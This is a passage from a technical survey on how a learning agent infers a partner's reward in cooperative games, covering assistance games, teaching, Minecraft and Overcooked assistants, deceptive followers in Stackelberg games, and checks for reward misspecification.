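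*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, studies a similar problem for general games, with a leader who faces one of several types of follower. Earlier work assumed that the leader knew all the payoffs and the probability of each type, and the paper extends this work to leaders who have to learn.

### When the partner has to infer the commitment

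So far, the partner has seen the commitment before responding. People dealing with a machine usually see only its past actions. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader who plays the same randomised strategy in every interaction. The follower responds to the frequencies of the leader's past actions as if they were the leader's true probabilities. The paper defines the inferability gap as the difference between what the leader would earn if the follower knew its strategy and what the leader actually earns.

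In their main example, a car approaches a pedestrian who wants to cross the road. The car's payoff comes first:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car proceeds | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

Let p be the probability that the car stops. Waiting gives the pedestrian 2p on average and crossing always gives 1, so a pedestrian who knows p waits if p is above one half. The car then earns 2(1 − p) on average, and its best strategy is to stop just over half the time, which earns it about 1.

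A pedestrian who has seen the car only once is easily misled. About half the time, the car proceeded on that occasion, so the pedestrian expects it to proceed again and crosses. The car then earns −8 if it proceeds, or −4 on average. Its expected payoff in the second interaction is therefore about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. A car that always stops earns 0, which is less than 1 but certain from the second interaction onwards.

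Intermediate strategies need many observations to do better than always stopping. With p = 0.6, the car earns 0.8 if the pedestrian waits and −3.2 on average if the pedestrian crosses, so the chance of a wrong estimate must be below 20%, which takes 17 observations.

Karabag and colleagues bound the gap for a Boltzmann-rational follower. If both players' payoffs are scaled to span a range of 1, the gap at interaction k is at most

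β n √m ν / (4 √(k − 1)), with ν = √(Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)),

where the leader has m actions with probabilities xᵢ and the follower has n actions. The quantity ν measures how random the leader's strategy is. It is 0 for a leader who always takes the same action and 0.71 for one who tosses a fair coin between two. The bound can be very loose. With two actions each, β = 10 and a fair coin, it is 5/√(k − 1), which exceeds the largest possible gap of 1 until the follower has seen 25 actions. But for a fully rational follower, the researchers also give a game in which a leader whose strategy is within ε of the best needs on the order of 1/ε² interactions before the gap falls below ε. The slow rate is therefore not just a weakness of the proof.

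The bound suggests giving up some payoff for a strategy that is easier to infer. Karabag and colleagues let the leader maximise its full-information payoff minus c × ν², where a larger c favours more predictable strategies. They tested this in 10,000 random games with four actions per player and followers with β = 100. With c = 100, the leader's strategies were deterministic and had a higher average payoff than those with c = 0 over the first 45 interactions. After that, the strategies with c = 0 were ahead, although they still fell short of their full-information payoff after 100 interactions. The earlier paper *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) also found that the ideal commitment for a fully informed follower can do badly if the follower has seen only finitely many actions.

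Karabag and colleagues then tested the car example with 24 people in a driving simulator. Each participant met two cars with different stopping probabilities, 15 times each. Among the cars that stopped more often than not, the one with p = 0.6 should have earned the most if drivers were fully informed, at 0.8 per interaction compared with 0.5 for p = 0.75 and 0.2 for p = 0.9. Instead, it earned less than both, and its average was negative. The participants' estimates mostly began near 50% and approached the true probability fastest for the most predictable cars. Only about eight people met each car, so the exact payoffs are uncertain, but the result for p = 0.6 agrees with the calculation that 15 meetings are too few.

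If the players share one reward, being predictable need not reduce the leader's payoff. Karabag and colleagues prove that, in one-shot games where the follower has a unique best outcome, the leader's best payoff under inference is lower than its best payoff under full information by at most the range of the difference between the players' payoffs. If the payoffs are identical, the leader loses nothing after the first interaction, because it can always play its part of the best joint outcome. This matches Lemma 2, which never requires the learner to randomise.

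Randomised queries are much less practical if the partner has to infer their probabilities. When the learner in the three-room game randomised between two pairs of doors to find the partner's threshold of 1/3, one of its queries used a probability of 5/16. A partner who had to infer that probability would need to see about 500 openings before the typical error in its estimate was as small as the gap between 5/16 and 1/3.

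Even deterministic commitments can mislead the learner if it keeps changing them, as the learning methods require. Suppose the learner has always opened A and B, and the partner has learned to take the first open door. If the learner switches to B and C and the partner doesn't notice, the partner will again take the first open door, which is now B. A learner who assumed the partner had seen the new commitment would record b ≥ c and permanently rule out the true reward.

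The learner could avoid this error by writing its inequalities for the environment the partner expected, which it can reconstruct from the actions the partner has seen. Kleine Büning and colleagues say their game could naturally be extended to a partner who observes only the learner's actions, but they do not analyse this case. In Maze-Maker, where an episode visits only a few states, the learner might have to repeat each commitment many times before the partner's response reflected it.

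## When the partner teaches, adapts or misleads

A partner who cares about later episodes has to consider what the learner will infer from its response. Its best choice may then differ from its best response to the current commitment, even though both players share the same reward.

The three-room game contains such a case. With true rewards of (3, 1, 2), the linear-programming loop can keep guessing rewards that tie A with C, even after observations have established that a ≥ c ≥ b. If it breaks ties at random, it opens B and C in one episode out of eight, loses 9 each time, and gains no information when the partner enters C.

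Suppose the partner enters B once instead. This loses another 9, but the learner adds the constraint b ≥ c and concludes that b = c. The only non-constant corner of the feasible set is now (1, 0, 0), so the learner opens A in every later episode. On average, the gains from this detour make up for its loss after eight episodes.

The lesson works even though the learner draws a false conclusion. The new constraint rules out the true reward, and a learner who later had to choose between B and C would think them equally good. The partner must also know how the learner infers rewards. If the partner entered B when A and B were open, only constant rewards would remain and the loop would never end.

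### A reward parameter that only the human sees

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which the best play can include teaching. The human is the partner and the robot is the learner. The initial state and a reward parameter θ are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then observe each other's choice. Both receive the same payoff R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot's policy can depend on all past states and actions but not on the payoffs. Researchers now usually call these games assistance games.

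Because the human and the robot receive the same payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, without a separate bonus for either. The best pair of policies has the highest expected payoff, averaged over θ.

In general, finding the best policies for two players with different private information can take doubly exponential time. Because the only private information here is θ, which never changes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a problem for one imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees only what both players see. At each step, it gives the robot an action and the human a list of actions, one for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the true θ, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ.

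This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a one-player problem in which the player acts on beliefs because it cannot see the whole state. It has one hidden state for every combination of world state and θ. The best policies depend only on the current state and the robot's belief, not the full history.

The lists make the problem large. If the learner in Maze-Maker knew the three reward locations and only had to find out which value was at each, there would be six possible rewards and 392 × 6 = 2,352 hidden states. With four partner actions and six learner actions, the coordinator would choose among 4⁶ × 6 = 24,576 instructions at every step, and it would have to plan for every belief it might reach.

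| | Commit and respond | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of play | Learner announces a policy, then the partner picks its own | Both act at every step |
| What the learner observes | Complete response or one trajectory per episode | States and human actions as they occur |
| What the partner maximises | Reward in the present episode | Reward over the whole game, including what the robot does with its lessons |
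| Knowledge of possible rewards | No probabilities needed for the linear-programming loop | Prior distribution known to both |
| Main computation | Linear program, then planning for one reward | Planning over beliefs for both players |

In an assistance game, the two players' policies have to fit each other, but nobody can program the human to follow the coordinator's list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies. The announcement in the commit-and-respond game also solves this problem, because the partner knows what the learner will do and can work out its response alone.

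### Why a good teacher may do the task badly

In the paper's main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

A human who only wanted to do her own part well would make two staples if θ were below 0.5, two paperclips if it were above 0.5, and one of each only if it were exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour makes 90 of whichever item she made, or 50 of each if she made one of each.

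Suppose θ = 0.49. If the human makes two staples, she earns 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns 1 and the robot adds 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1 in the robot's round. In general, the total is 92(1 − θ) if she makes two staples, 92θ if she makes two paperclips, and 51 if she makes one of each, so one of each is best for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

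A robot that took her choice literally would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. In this example the mistake is harmless, because 50 of each is the right choice for the whole range. The robot also does well to plan for the average of the θ values it still considers possible, because the human has no further move. In the earlier game with three closed rooms, planning for the average reward was a mistake because the partner could still use what it knew.

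Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a grid world. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the steps, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. The reward was a weighted sum of three or ten location features, and the robot inferred the weights with a standard method that assumes noisily optimal behaviour. An expert human maximised reward during the demonstration. A teaching human chose the path τ that maximised

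reward of τ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with the true weights, and η sets how much teaching matters. In the illustrated example the expert walks to the highest reward and stays there, while the teacher visits both regions of high reward.

Across 500 random rewards, the robot had lower regret after the teaching path, with both three and ten features. It also estimated the weights more accurately. The advantage was consistent (F above 962, p below 0.0001), but these tests don't measure how much reward it was worth. The teacher knew the robot's inference method, which real people usually don't.

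Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the teacher's behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish the many rewards that share an optimal path, whatever the teacher does.

### Learners that expect to be taught

The robot in this experiment still assumed the human was an expert doing the task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail, using an example with only two blocks.

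A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the human first. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot assigns the wide shape prior probability b.

A human who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot, she does so half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape is therefore

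b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.2 this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block. For any b below one third, a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it, however reliably she acts.

The robot can resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the human has anticipated it. A human who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting at the top, and doing so makes her goal clear. A teaching human would therefore start at the side only if she wanted the wide shape, so a robot that reasons this way can infer her goal from her first move.

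If b = 0.2 and both players otherwise act perfectly, the robot completes the wrong shape this often:

| | Robot expects ordinary work | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Human only works on the task | 20% | 40% |
| Human teaches | 20% | 0% |

If a robot expects the human to teach and she doesn't, its error rate doubles. Other researchers have objected to such robots because of this sensitivity. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that these robots at least respond to what the human does. The table supports this, since a human who notices the 40% error can avoid it by starting at the top, but nothing she does will help her with the robot that expects ordinary work.

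The teacher also has to be fairly reliable. In the paper's model, each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1. If the teacher is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and imagines an equally noisy robot, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the wide shape from 20% to only 31%. Her β has to exceed about 2.7 before the robot builds the wide shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signalling actions and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Their algorithm checks both conditions and takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human and robot actions. The office example fails the second condition, because making one of each lowers the human's reward by 0.02 when θ = 0.49. So far they have tested the algorithm only on the block shapes, without human participants.

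The method also needs an initial difference between the partner's actions. When only one door is open in the two-door game, the partner's actions don't affect the outcome. A literal learner ignores them, so a teacher who anticipates this has no reason to prefer one action over another. The players could solve the game after a single episode if they had agreed before play began that the partner would always push towards the rewarded room.

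### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with a handful of goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid in the video game Minecraft, following a plan that only the human can see. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

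One approach is to fix a model of the human and then look for the assistant's best response to it. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, failed at this in a block-building task. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates inferring the human's plan from choosing the assistant's actions. Its neural network has four outputs: a suggested action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block type at every location, and a prediction of the human's next action. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate possible continuations before the assistant acts. The block prediction is an inferred reward, although the network learns to make it from past games instead of applying Bayes' rule to each possible house.

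The first test used a human model that imitates recorded players, over 1,000 houses that the assistant had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the tree search after training made no difference, so the advantage did not come from extra computation during play.

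A human model trained for reward with some added randomness, close to the Boltzmann-rational partner, predicted real players' actions far worse than imitation did. It also built too fast, completing 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Pure imitation was too slow, completing 41%. A combination of imitation and tree search completed 75% and predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with it. Assistants trained with the purely reward-driven models performed worst.

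Sixteen people then built the same house five times, once for practice and once under each of four conditions in varying order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such helpers. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones.

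The imitating assistant trained on 10,000 simulated episodes without a helper and only nine recorded episodes of expert help. The gap between 3.1 and 1.7 therefore partly reflects how few examples of expert help it had.

These experiments solve only the assistant's half of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined. The assistant responds optimally or nearly optimally to a fixed human model, but the modeled human doesn't choose actions to teach the assistant. The model includes teaching only to the extent that the five recorded players taught their human helper.

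### Adapting to a partner without estimating a reward

A learner could also skip inferring the reward and directly predict which action would suit the partner's behaviour. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to do this. They first create partners with hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes, and train a well-matched teammate for each one. They then train CooT on records of these pairs playing together to predict the teammate's next action. With a new partner, CooT takes the records of its last five episodes as input and adapts without further training.

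The main test is Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. CooT trained on 36 partners, then played 50 episodes with each of 10 to 15 new ones in five kitchens. It averaged 68.8 points per episode, 57% of what a teammate trained for the particular partner achieved. The strongest standard method, which trains a single policy against many partners, averaged 56.2 points, or 44%. Most of CooT's lead came from one kitchen where the players work in separate zones. It averaged 101.9 points there, compared with 55.0 for the standard method, but simply imitating the well-matched teammates also reached 99.0. CooT led by smaller margins in two kitchens that require close coordination, and the standard method scored slightly higher in the other two.

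Two methods that compress the partner's behaviour into a short summary scored 40.2 and 35.9 points, lower than the method that did not attempt this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the summaries lose details that matter for coordination. CooT's performance fell when it received more than five episodes of history, probably because the older ones no longer reflected how the partner was playing. When the researchers replaced the partner without warning, CooT recovered within six episodes.

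CooT also worked with people. Thirty-six participants played eight rounds with each of four agents in one kitchen. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next best agent, and half preferred CooT.

CooT doesn't show that a learner can do without an inferred reward in the cooperative game. It is trained to make soups and its records include the points scored, so it only has to infer the partner's habits. A learner that never sees a reward would have no such records. It could train on simulated partners with many possible joint rewards, but those rewards would need to cover a realistic range.

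### A small difference in interests

A partner that truly shares the learner's reward gains nothing by steering the learner towards worse commitments, because it shares any loss that results. In the three-room game, the partner that entered B left the learner with a false belief, but that belief improved their joint play.

A slight difference in interests can change this. Suppose entering room A is worth 2 to both players. Entering room C is worth either 2.1 or 3 to both, and only the partner knows which. The learner, but not the partner, loses 0.5 by opening the door to C. The learner should therefore choose C if it is worth 3, for a net 2.5, but choose A if C is worth 2.1, since C would then net only 1.6.

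To find out how much the partner values C, the learner opens both doors once, with a route to C that takes one extra step. With γ = 0.9, that step lowers C's value to the partner from 2.1 to 1.89, or from 3 to 2.7. If the undiscounted value is 2.1, an honest partner enters A, and the learner opens only A from then on.

The partner does better by entering C. This lowers its payoff by 0.11 in that episode, but the learner infers that C is worth 3 and opens it in every later episode. The partner then gets 2.1 instead of 2 each time, which makes up the loss after two episodes. The learner gets 1.6 instead of 2 for as long as its estimate stays wrong. If the penalty for opening the door also applied to the partner, misleading the learner would reduce the partner's payoff by 0.4 per episode.

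The partner needs to know how its responses affect the learner. Yu and Chen study leaders who learn from their own rewards. A follower who sees only its own rewards does best by responding honestly, but one who also knows the leader's rewards can manipulate the leader. In their example, the follower responds badly to one of the leader's two actions so that the action looks poor to the leader. The leader then settles on the other action, and the follower's payoff rises from 0.1 to 1.

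### Followers who imitate another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) considers followers who consistently act as if they had someone else's payoffs. In its example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher raids one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A, who values area 1 especially highly, or type B, who values both areas equally.

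Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then earns 0 and the ranger earns 0.5. Against type B, the ranger should divide its time equally, which earns it 0. But if a type-A poacher always responds as type B would, the ranger also divides its time equally against type A. The poacher then earns 1 by raiding area 1, and the ranger earns 0 whichever type it faces.

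The proposed remedy is for the leader to commit in advance to a menu of strategies, one for each type it might infer. Against an apparent type B, the ranger patrols area 1 just over half the time. A type-B poacher then raids area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by only about 0.005. A type-A poacher pretending to be type B would also have to raid area 2, where it would earn −1/3, so it prefers to reveal its type and earn 0. The ranger's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2475.

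The ranger needs to know which types are possible and how likely each one is, and an impostor has to raid as the type it claims to be would. Gan and colleagues also prove that finding even an approximately optimal menu is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the ranger may randomise between entries and uses only menus under which honesty is always optimal.

Deception can also help both players. In a leader-follower version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation. The leader is then willing to cooperate, and each player gets −1 instead of −2.

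The follower has more freedom when there is no fixed list of types. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the follower can then compute its most profitable false payoffs in polynomial time. In one of the paper's games, a follower that would earn 0.1 by acting honestly can earn almost 1 by faking its payoffs, while the leader's payoff falls from 0.9 to almost 0.

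A leader can catch a follower that fakes its payoffs carelessly, because some patterns of responses do not fit any payoffs. But Birmpas and colleagues find that the follower loses nothing by keeping its responses consistent with some set of payoffs. A learner who checked whether some non-constant reward fitted every response would therefore miss a skilled deceiver.

### Partners who look ahead

Imitation pays because the learner acts on what it has inferred. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, reduce the temptation by making the learner react slowly. They assume that the follower discounts each later round by a factor γ and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the leader waits D rounds before using a response, the follower can gain at most

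γ^D / (1 − γ)

from influencing later play, so it will not give up more than that in the present round. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds brings this below 0.1.

In the example with the expensive door, the lie reduces the partner's reward by 0.11, but adds 0.1 per episode once the learner reacts. If the partner values each episode at 0.9 times the one before, the lie stops being worthwhile when the learner waits 21 episodes before reacting. If the factor is 0.99, the learner would have to wait 449 episodes.

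Delay makes the follower's responses nearly but not exactly optimal, so the leader also needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors, which the linear-programming loop doesn't. Haghtalab and colleagues design suitable algorithms for several kinds of games. For a defender who protects n targets, their algorithm uses a number of queries roughly proportional to n, while the best earlier method needed on the order of n³. If the leader doesn't know γ, in some of these games it can run several copies of the algorithm with increasingly long delays.

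*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) points out that this approach requires a follower who is less patient than the leader. The paper analyzes the average case instead of the worst case and finds that an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games.

Slow reactions also discourage teaching. When the partner in the three-room game entered B to teach the learner, it gave up 9 to save an average of 9/8 in every later episode. If it values each episode at 0.9 times the one before, these savings are worth 10.1 when the learner reacts in the next episode but only 8.2 when it reacts in the third. The partner would therefore not teach a learner that waited 21 episodes as a precaution against lies.

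## Testing whether the inferred reward can be relied on

Nobody can measure the learner's regret outside an experiment, but the learner can run four checks on its estimate of the reward. The order matters because failing an early check makes the later results meaningless.

### Do the responses contradict each other?

The constant reward always satisfies the linear program, so the sign of failure is that the program returns only constant rewards. If any other reward were feasible, solving with a random objective would return a non-constant reward with probability at least one half, and the probability of twenty constant solutions in a row would be below one in a million. After twenty in a row, the learner should therefore stop redrawing the objective and look for the cause of the failure.

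Slack variables can locate the offending episode. The learner gives each episode i a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 and relaxes that episode's inequalities to

(P_response − P_b)(I − γP_response)⁻¹ r + ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every partner action b.

The learner then looks for the reward that needs the smallest total slack. An episode's slack, multiplied by γ, is the most that the partner could have gained in that episode by changing a single action. The constant reward needs no slack, so the learner has to exclude it, which it can do by fixing one state's reward at zero while all rewards still sum to one. It solves the program once for each state and keeps the solution with the least slack. This means solving three programs for the three rooms and 392 for Maze-Maker.

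In the three-room game with true rewards of (3, 1, 2), the partner mistakenly entered B instead of A, then correctly chose A over C and C over B. That single mistake left only constant rewards feasible. Suppose the learner now repeats each pair of doors once and the partner makes no mistakes.

| Room whose reward is fixed at zero | Least total slack after three episodes | Least total slack after six episodes |
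|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 10 |
| A | 5 | 15 |

After three episodes, no calculation could show which one contained the mistake, because each was an equally good candidate. After six, the best solution puts all the slack in the first episode. Its reward is (½, 0, ½), which wrongly ranks A and C equal, because minimising slack favours rewards under which the mistake loses little reward. The learner should therefore use slack only to find the bad episode, then remove that episode and solve the original program again. The remaining responses give the correct ranking, a ≥ c ≥ b.

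The pattern of slack suggests its cause. If one episode needs slack but other episodes with the same commitment don't, the partner probably made a mistake. If the same commitment needs slack every time, the learner may have the wrong transitions for it, or the partner may have misunderstood the announcement. Slack in the same states under many commitments suggests that the reward depends on something missing from the state. For example, a learner in Maze-Maker that recorded only the cart's position would see the partner go north from a cell before collecting a reward and south from the same cell afterwards. If most episodes need slack, the partner makes mistakes routinely, and the learner should use the likelihood for an erring partner instead.

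### Does the reward predict a new response?

Responses can be consistent and still mislead the learner. Suppose the partner correctly chooses A over B, enters C instead of A by mistake, and then correctly chooses C over B. These choices fit the ranking C, A, B without any slack. The learner may then open B and C in every episode. The partner will enter C each time, as the learner expects, and the players will lose 9 per episode.

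Agreement with the partner's old responses is no evidence for the inferred reward, because the learner chose the reward to fit them. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier findings that inverse reinforcement learning tends to overfit to the transitions under which the expert acted, and can fail after minor changes to them. To test the reward, the learner therefore needs the partner's response to a commitment that it did not use for fitting.

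Even a new response from the partner tests the model only if every reward still in the feasible set predicts the same action. If their predictions differ, any action will fit some of them, so the response narrows the set but cannot show that the learner's assumptions are wrong.

In the three-room game the learner has used every fixed pair of doors, so it has to randomise. It commits to opening A and B with probability 0.4, and B and C otherwise. As before, the partner must choose between the first and the second open door before it sees which pair is open. The second door's advantage is

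0.6(c − b) − 0.4(a − b)

per step, which is positive for every non-constant reward with c ≥ a ≥ b. The learner can therefore write down its prediction in advance: the partner will take the second door. Under the true rewards, however, the first door is worth 1.8 per step and the second 1.6, so the partner takes the first.

This test has a regret of 10.8, slightly more than that of one episode with B and C open. A single failed prediction could be due to a mistake, so the learner should repeat the test. If the partner takes the first door again, the learner can add both responses to its list and use slack to look for the earlier error.

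In a larger game, the learner could set aside every fifth commitment and its response, and fit the reward to the rest. It would then count correct predictions only in states where every reward that still fits favours the same action. Random guessing gets a quarter of the moves right in Maze-Maker. A tougher baseline is to predict that the partner will repeat its move from the most similar earlier maze. If the inferred reward does no better than this, the learner may have learned the partner's habits instead of its goal. The inferred reward can still pass this test if the partner consistently imitates someone with different preferences.

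### Would another feasible reward change the commitment?

The learner doesn't need to know the reward exactly if one commitment is good under every reward that remains. With an optimal partner, the largest regret that a commitment π₁ could have is

ρ(π₁) = max over π and r of min over π₂ of [ V(π; r) − V(π₁, π₂; r) ].

Here π is any joint policy the players might have used instead, r is any feasible reward, and π₂ is any response to π₁. The minimum is over π₂ because the partner will choose the response with the highest value. For a fixed π, the calculation is a linear program that maximises t subject to r being feasible and t ≤ V(π; r) − V(π₁, π₂; r) for every response π₂.

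Suppose the learner knows only that a ≥ b and considers opening A and C. Only entering B could be better. The program then requires t ≤ 9(b − a) and t ≤ 9(b − c), and since a ≥ b, t cannot exceed zero. The learner can therefore stop after a single response. It doesn't know whether A or C is better, but the partner does. If it opened A and B instead, the regret could be as high as 9, because C might have all the reward.

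Maze-Maker has far too many alternatives and responses to list. Checking a sample of alternatives gives a lower bound on the risk, provided the learner compares each one with the partner's best response. This can show that a commitment is still risky, but not that it is safe.

A cruder calculation gives an upper bound. Suppose the learner plans with the reward r̂, and every remaining reward can be rescaled and shifted to lie within e of r̂ in each state. An optimal partner does at least as well as the learner planned, and the discounted visits of any two joint policies differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) in total. The regret on the scale of r̂ is therefore at most

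2γe / (1 − γ),

or 18e when γ = 0.9. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the learner would have to know every state's reward to within about 0.0056. This is much stricter than most decisions require, because the bound allows for errors in exactly the states where they would do the most harm.

With n episodes left, further queries can increase total reward by at most nρ over keeping the current commitment. The learner should stop querying once the next query would reduce it by more than that. In the two-door game, ρ is 1 for a single open door. Opening both doors reduces reward by only 0.1 and brings ρ down to 0, so that query is worthwhile even if only one episode follows it.

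A learner with a probability distribution over rewards can use the average regret instead of the largest, computed from the samples Algorithm 4 already produces. If either measure stays high after many queries, the learner's commitments probably leave the partner no choice that matters.

### How much depends on the model of the partner?

A reward can pass the first three checks and still depend on a wrong assumption about how the partner chooses. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show which wrong assumptions are harmless when the observer has unlimited data from one environment. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. By contrast, an observer who wrongly assumes the Boltzmann model still infers a reward with the right optimal policies if the observed agent takes every action with positive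 probability and takes the best actions most often. If only β is wrong, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly.

That guarantee is weaker in the cooperative game, where the learner has to choose between environments. Suppose the partner picks the better room 90% of the time, however large the difference. The learner sees equally many choices from each pair of doors and fits a Boltzmann model. The best fit ranks the rooms correctly, with C halfway between A and B. But it predicts that the partner will choose A over B 96% of the time and A over C only 84% of the time. On the scale of the true rewards, the two commitments that include A have these values:

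| Open doors | Partner errs 10% of the time | Partner follows the fitted Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25.2 | 26.3 |
| A and C | 26.1 | 25.5 |

The learner opens A and B because it predicts that the partner will almost never enter B, and it loses 0.9 per episode. One practical check is to fit the reward under several models of the partner and compare the resulting commitments. If the commitments differ, the learner can compare the losses and look for a response that distinguishes the models. Here, about 100 episodes with A and B open would usually be enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 4% one.

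Worst-case results are much less reassuring. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). For any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to an error of almost 1 in the inferred reward.

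In the three-room game, a small error in the estimate of the partner's policy can reverse the inferred ranking of A and B. With β = 0.5, a partner enters A 50.1% of the time if A is better for it by 0.001 per step, and 49.9% of the time if B is better by the same amount. If the partner entered A 95% of the time, a small error in that figure could not reverse the ranking.

The same paper proves that the usual models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor or transition function is even slightly wrong. An error of 0.5 corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the inferred and true rewards, after removing differences that don't affect how they rank policies. These proofs allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards might remove some of the counterexamples. For example, the proof for transitions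 moves reward between possible next states, which is impossible if the reward depends only on the present state. Even with state-only rewards, though, Metelli and colleagues' counterexample shows that a tiny error in the transitions can reverse the inferred ranking of two states.

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor for its partner can also rule out the true reward. Suppose the partner can collect only one of two rewards, one a step away and the other six steps away. With discount factor γ, it prefers the distant reward if that reward is more than γ⁻⁵ times the nearer one, which is 1.69 times for γ = 0.9 and 1.29 times for γ = 0.95. If the nearer reward is 2, the distant one is 3, and the partner's discount factor is 0.95, it walks to the distant one. A learner that assumes 0.9 concludes that the distant reward is at least 1.69 times the nearer one, when the true ratio is 1.5.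 With these two discount factors, only ratios between 1.29 and 1.69 cause this error, and the range shrinks as the learner's assumption gets closer to the partner's actual discount factor.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find both instability and a condition that prevents it. When actions are continuous, a demonstrator can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a squared error of more than half the largest possible one. The proof makes the demonstrator deviate at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. If the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, then

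expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour.

The constant c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Roughly, the condition requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it doesn't become more attractive as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

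With A and B open and an assumed β of 0.5, c is about 0.22. Suppose the true difference between the rooms is 0.67, and the partner enters A 90% of the time instead of the predicted 95% because its real β is 0.37. The divergence is 0.024, so the bound limits the typical error in the difference to about 0.46. With enough data, the learner would estimate the difference as 0.49, an error of 0.18. This error is harmless because it only rescales the reward. It illustrates Skalse and Abate's objection to measuring error as the distance between reward parameters. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice.

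Experiments suggest that using the wrong kind of model is worse than getting its parameters slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases and human demonstrations in grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, and found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming Boltzmann rationality made inference much worse when simulated people were irrational in a different way, both on random decision problems and in a driving task. Assuming the right type of irrationality with a wrong parameter often worked much better. For a short-sighted person, even the wrong type of short-sightedness was a better assumption than Boltzmann rationality. A learner comparing partner models should therefore include a short-sighted one, not just several values of β.

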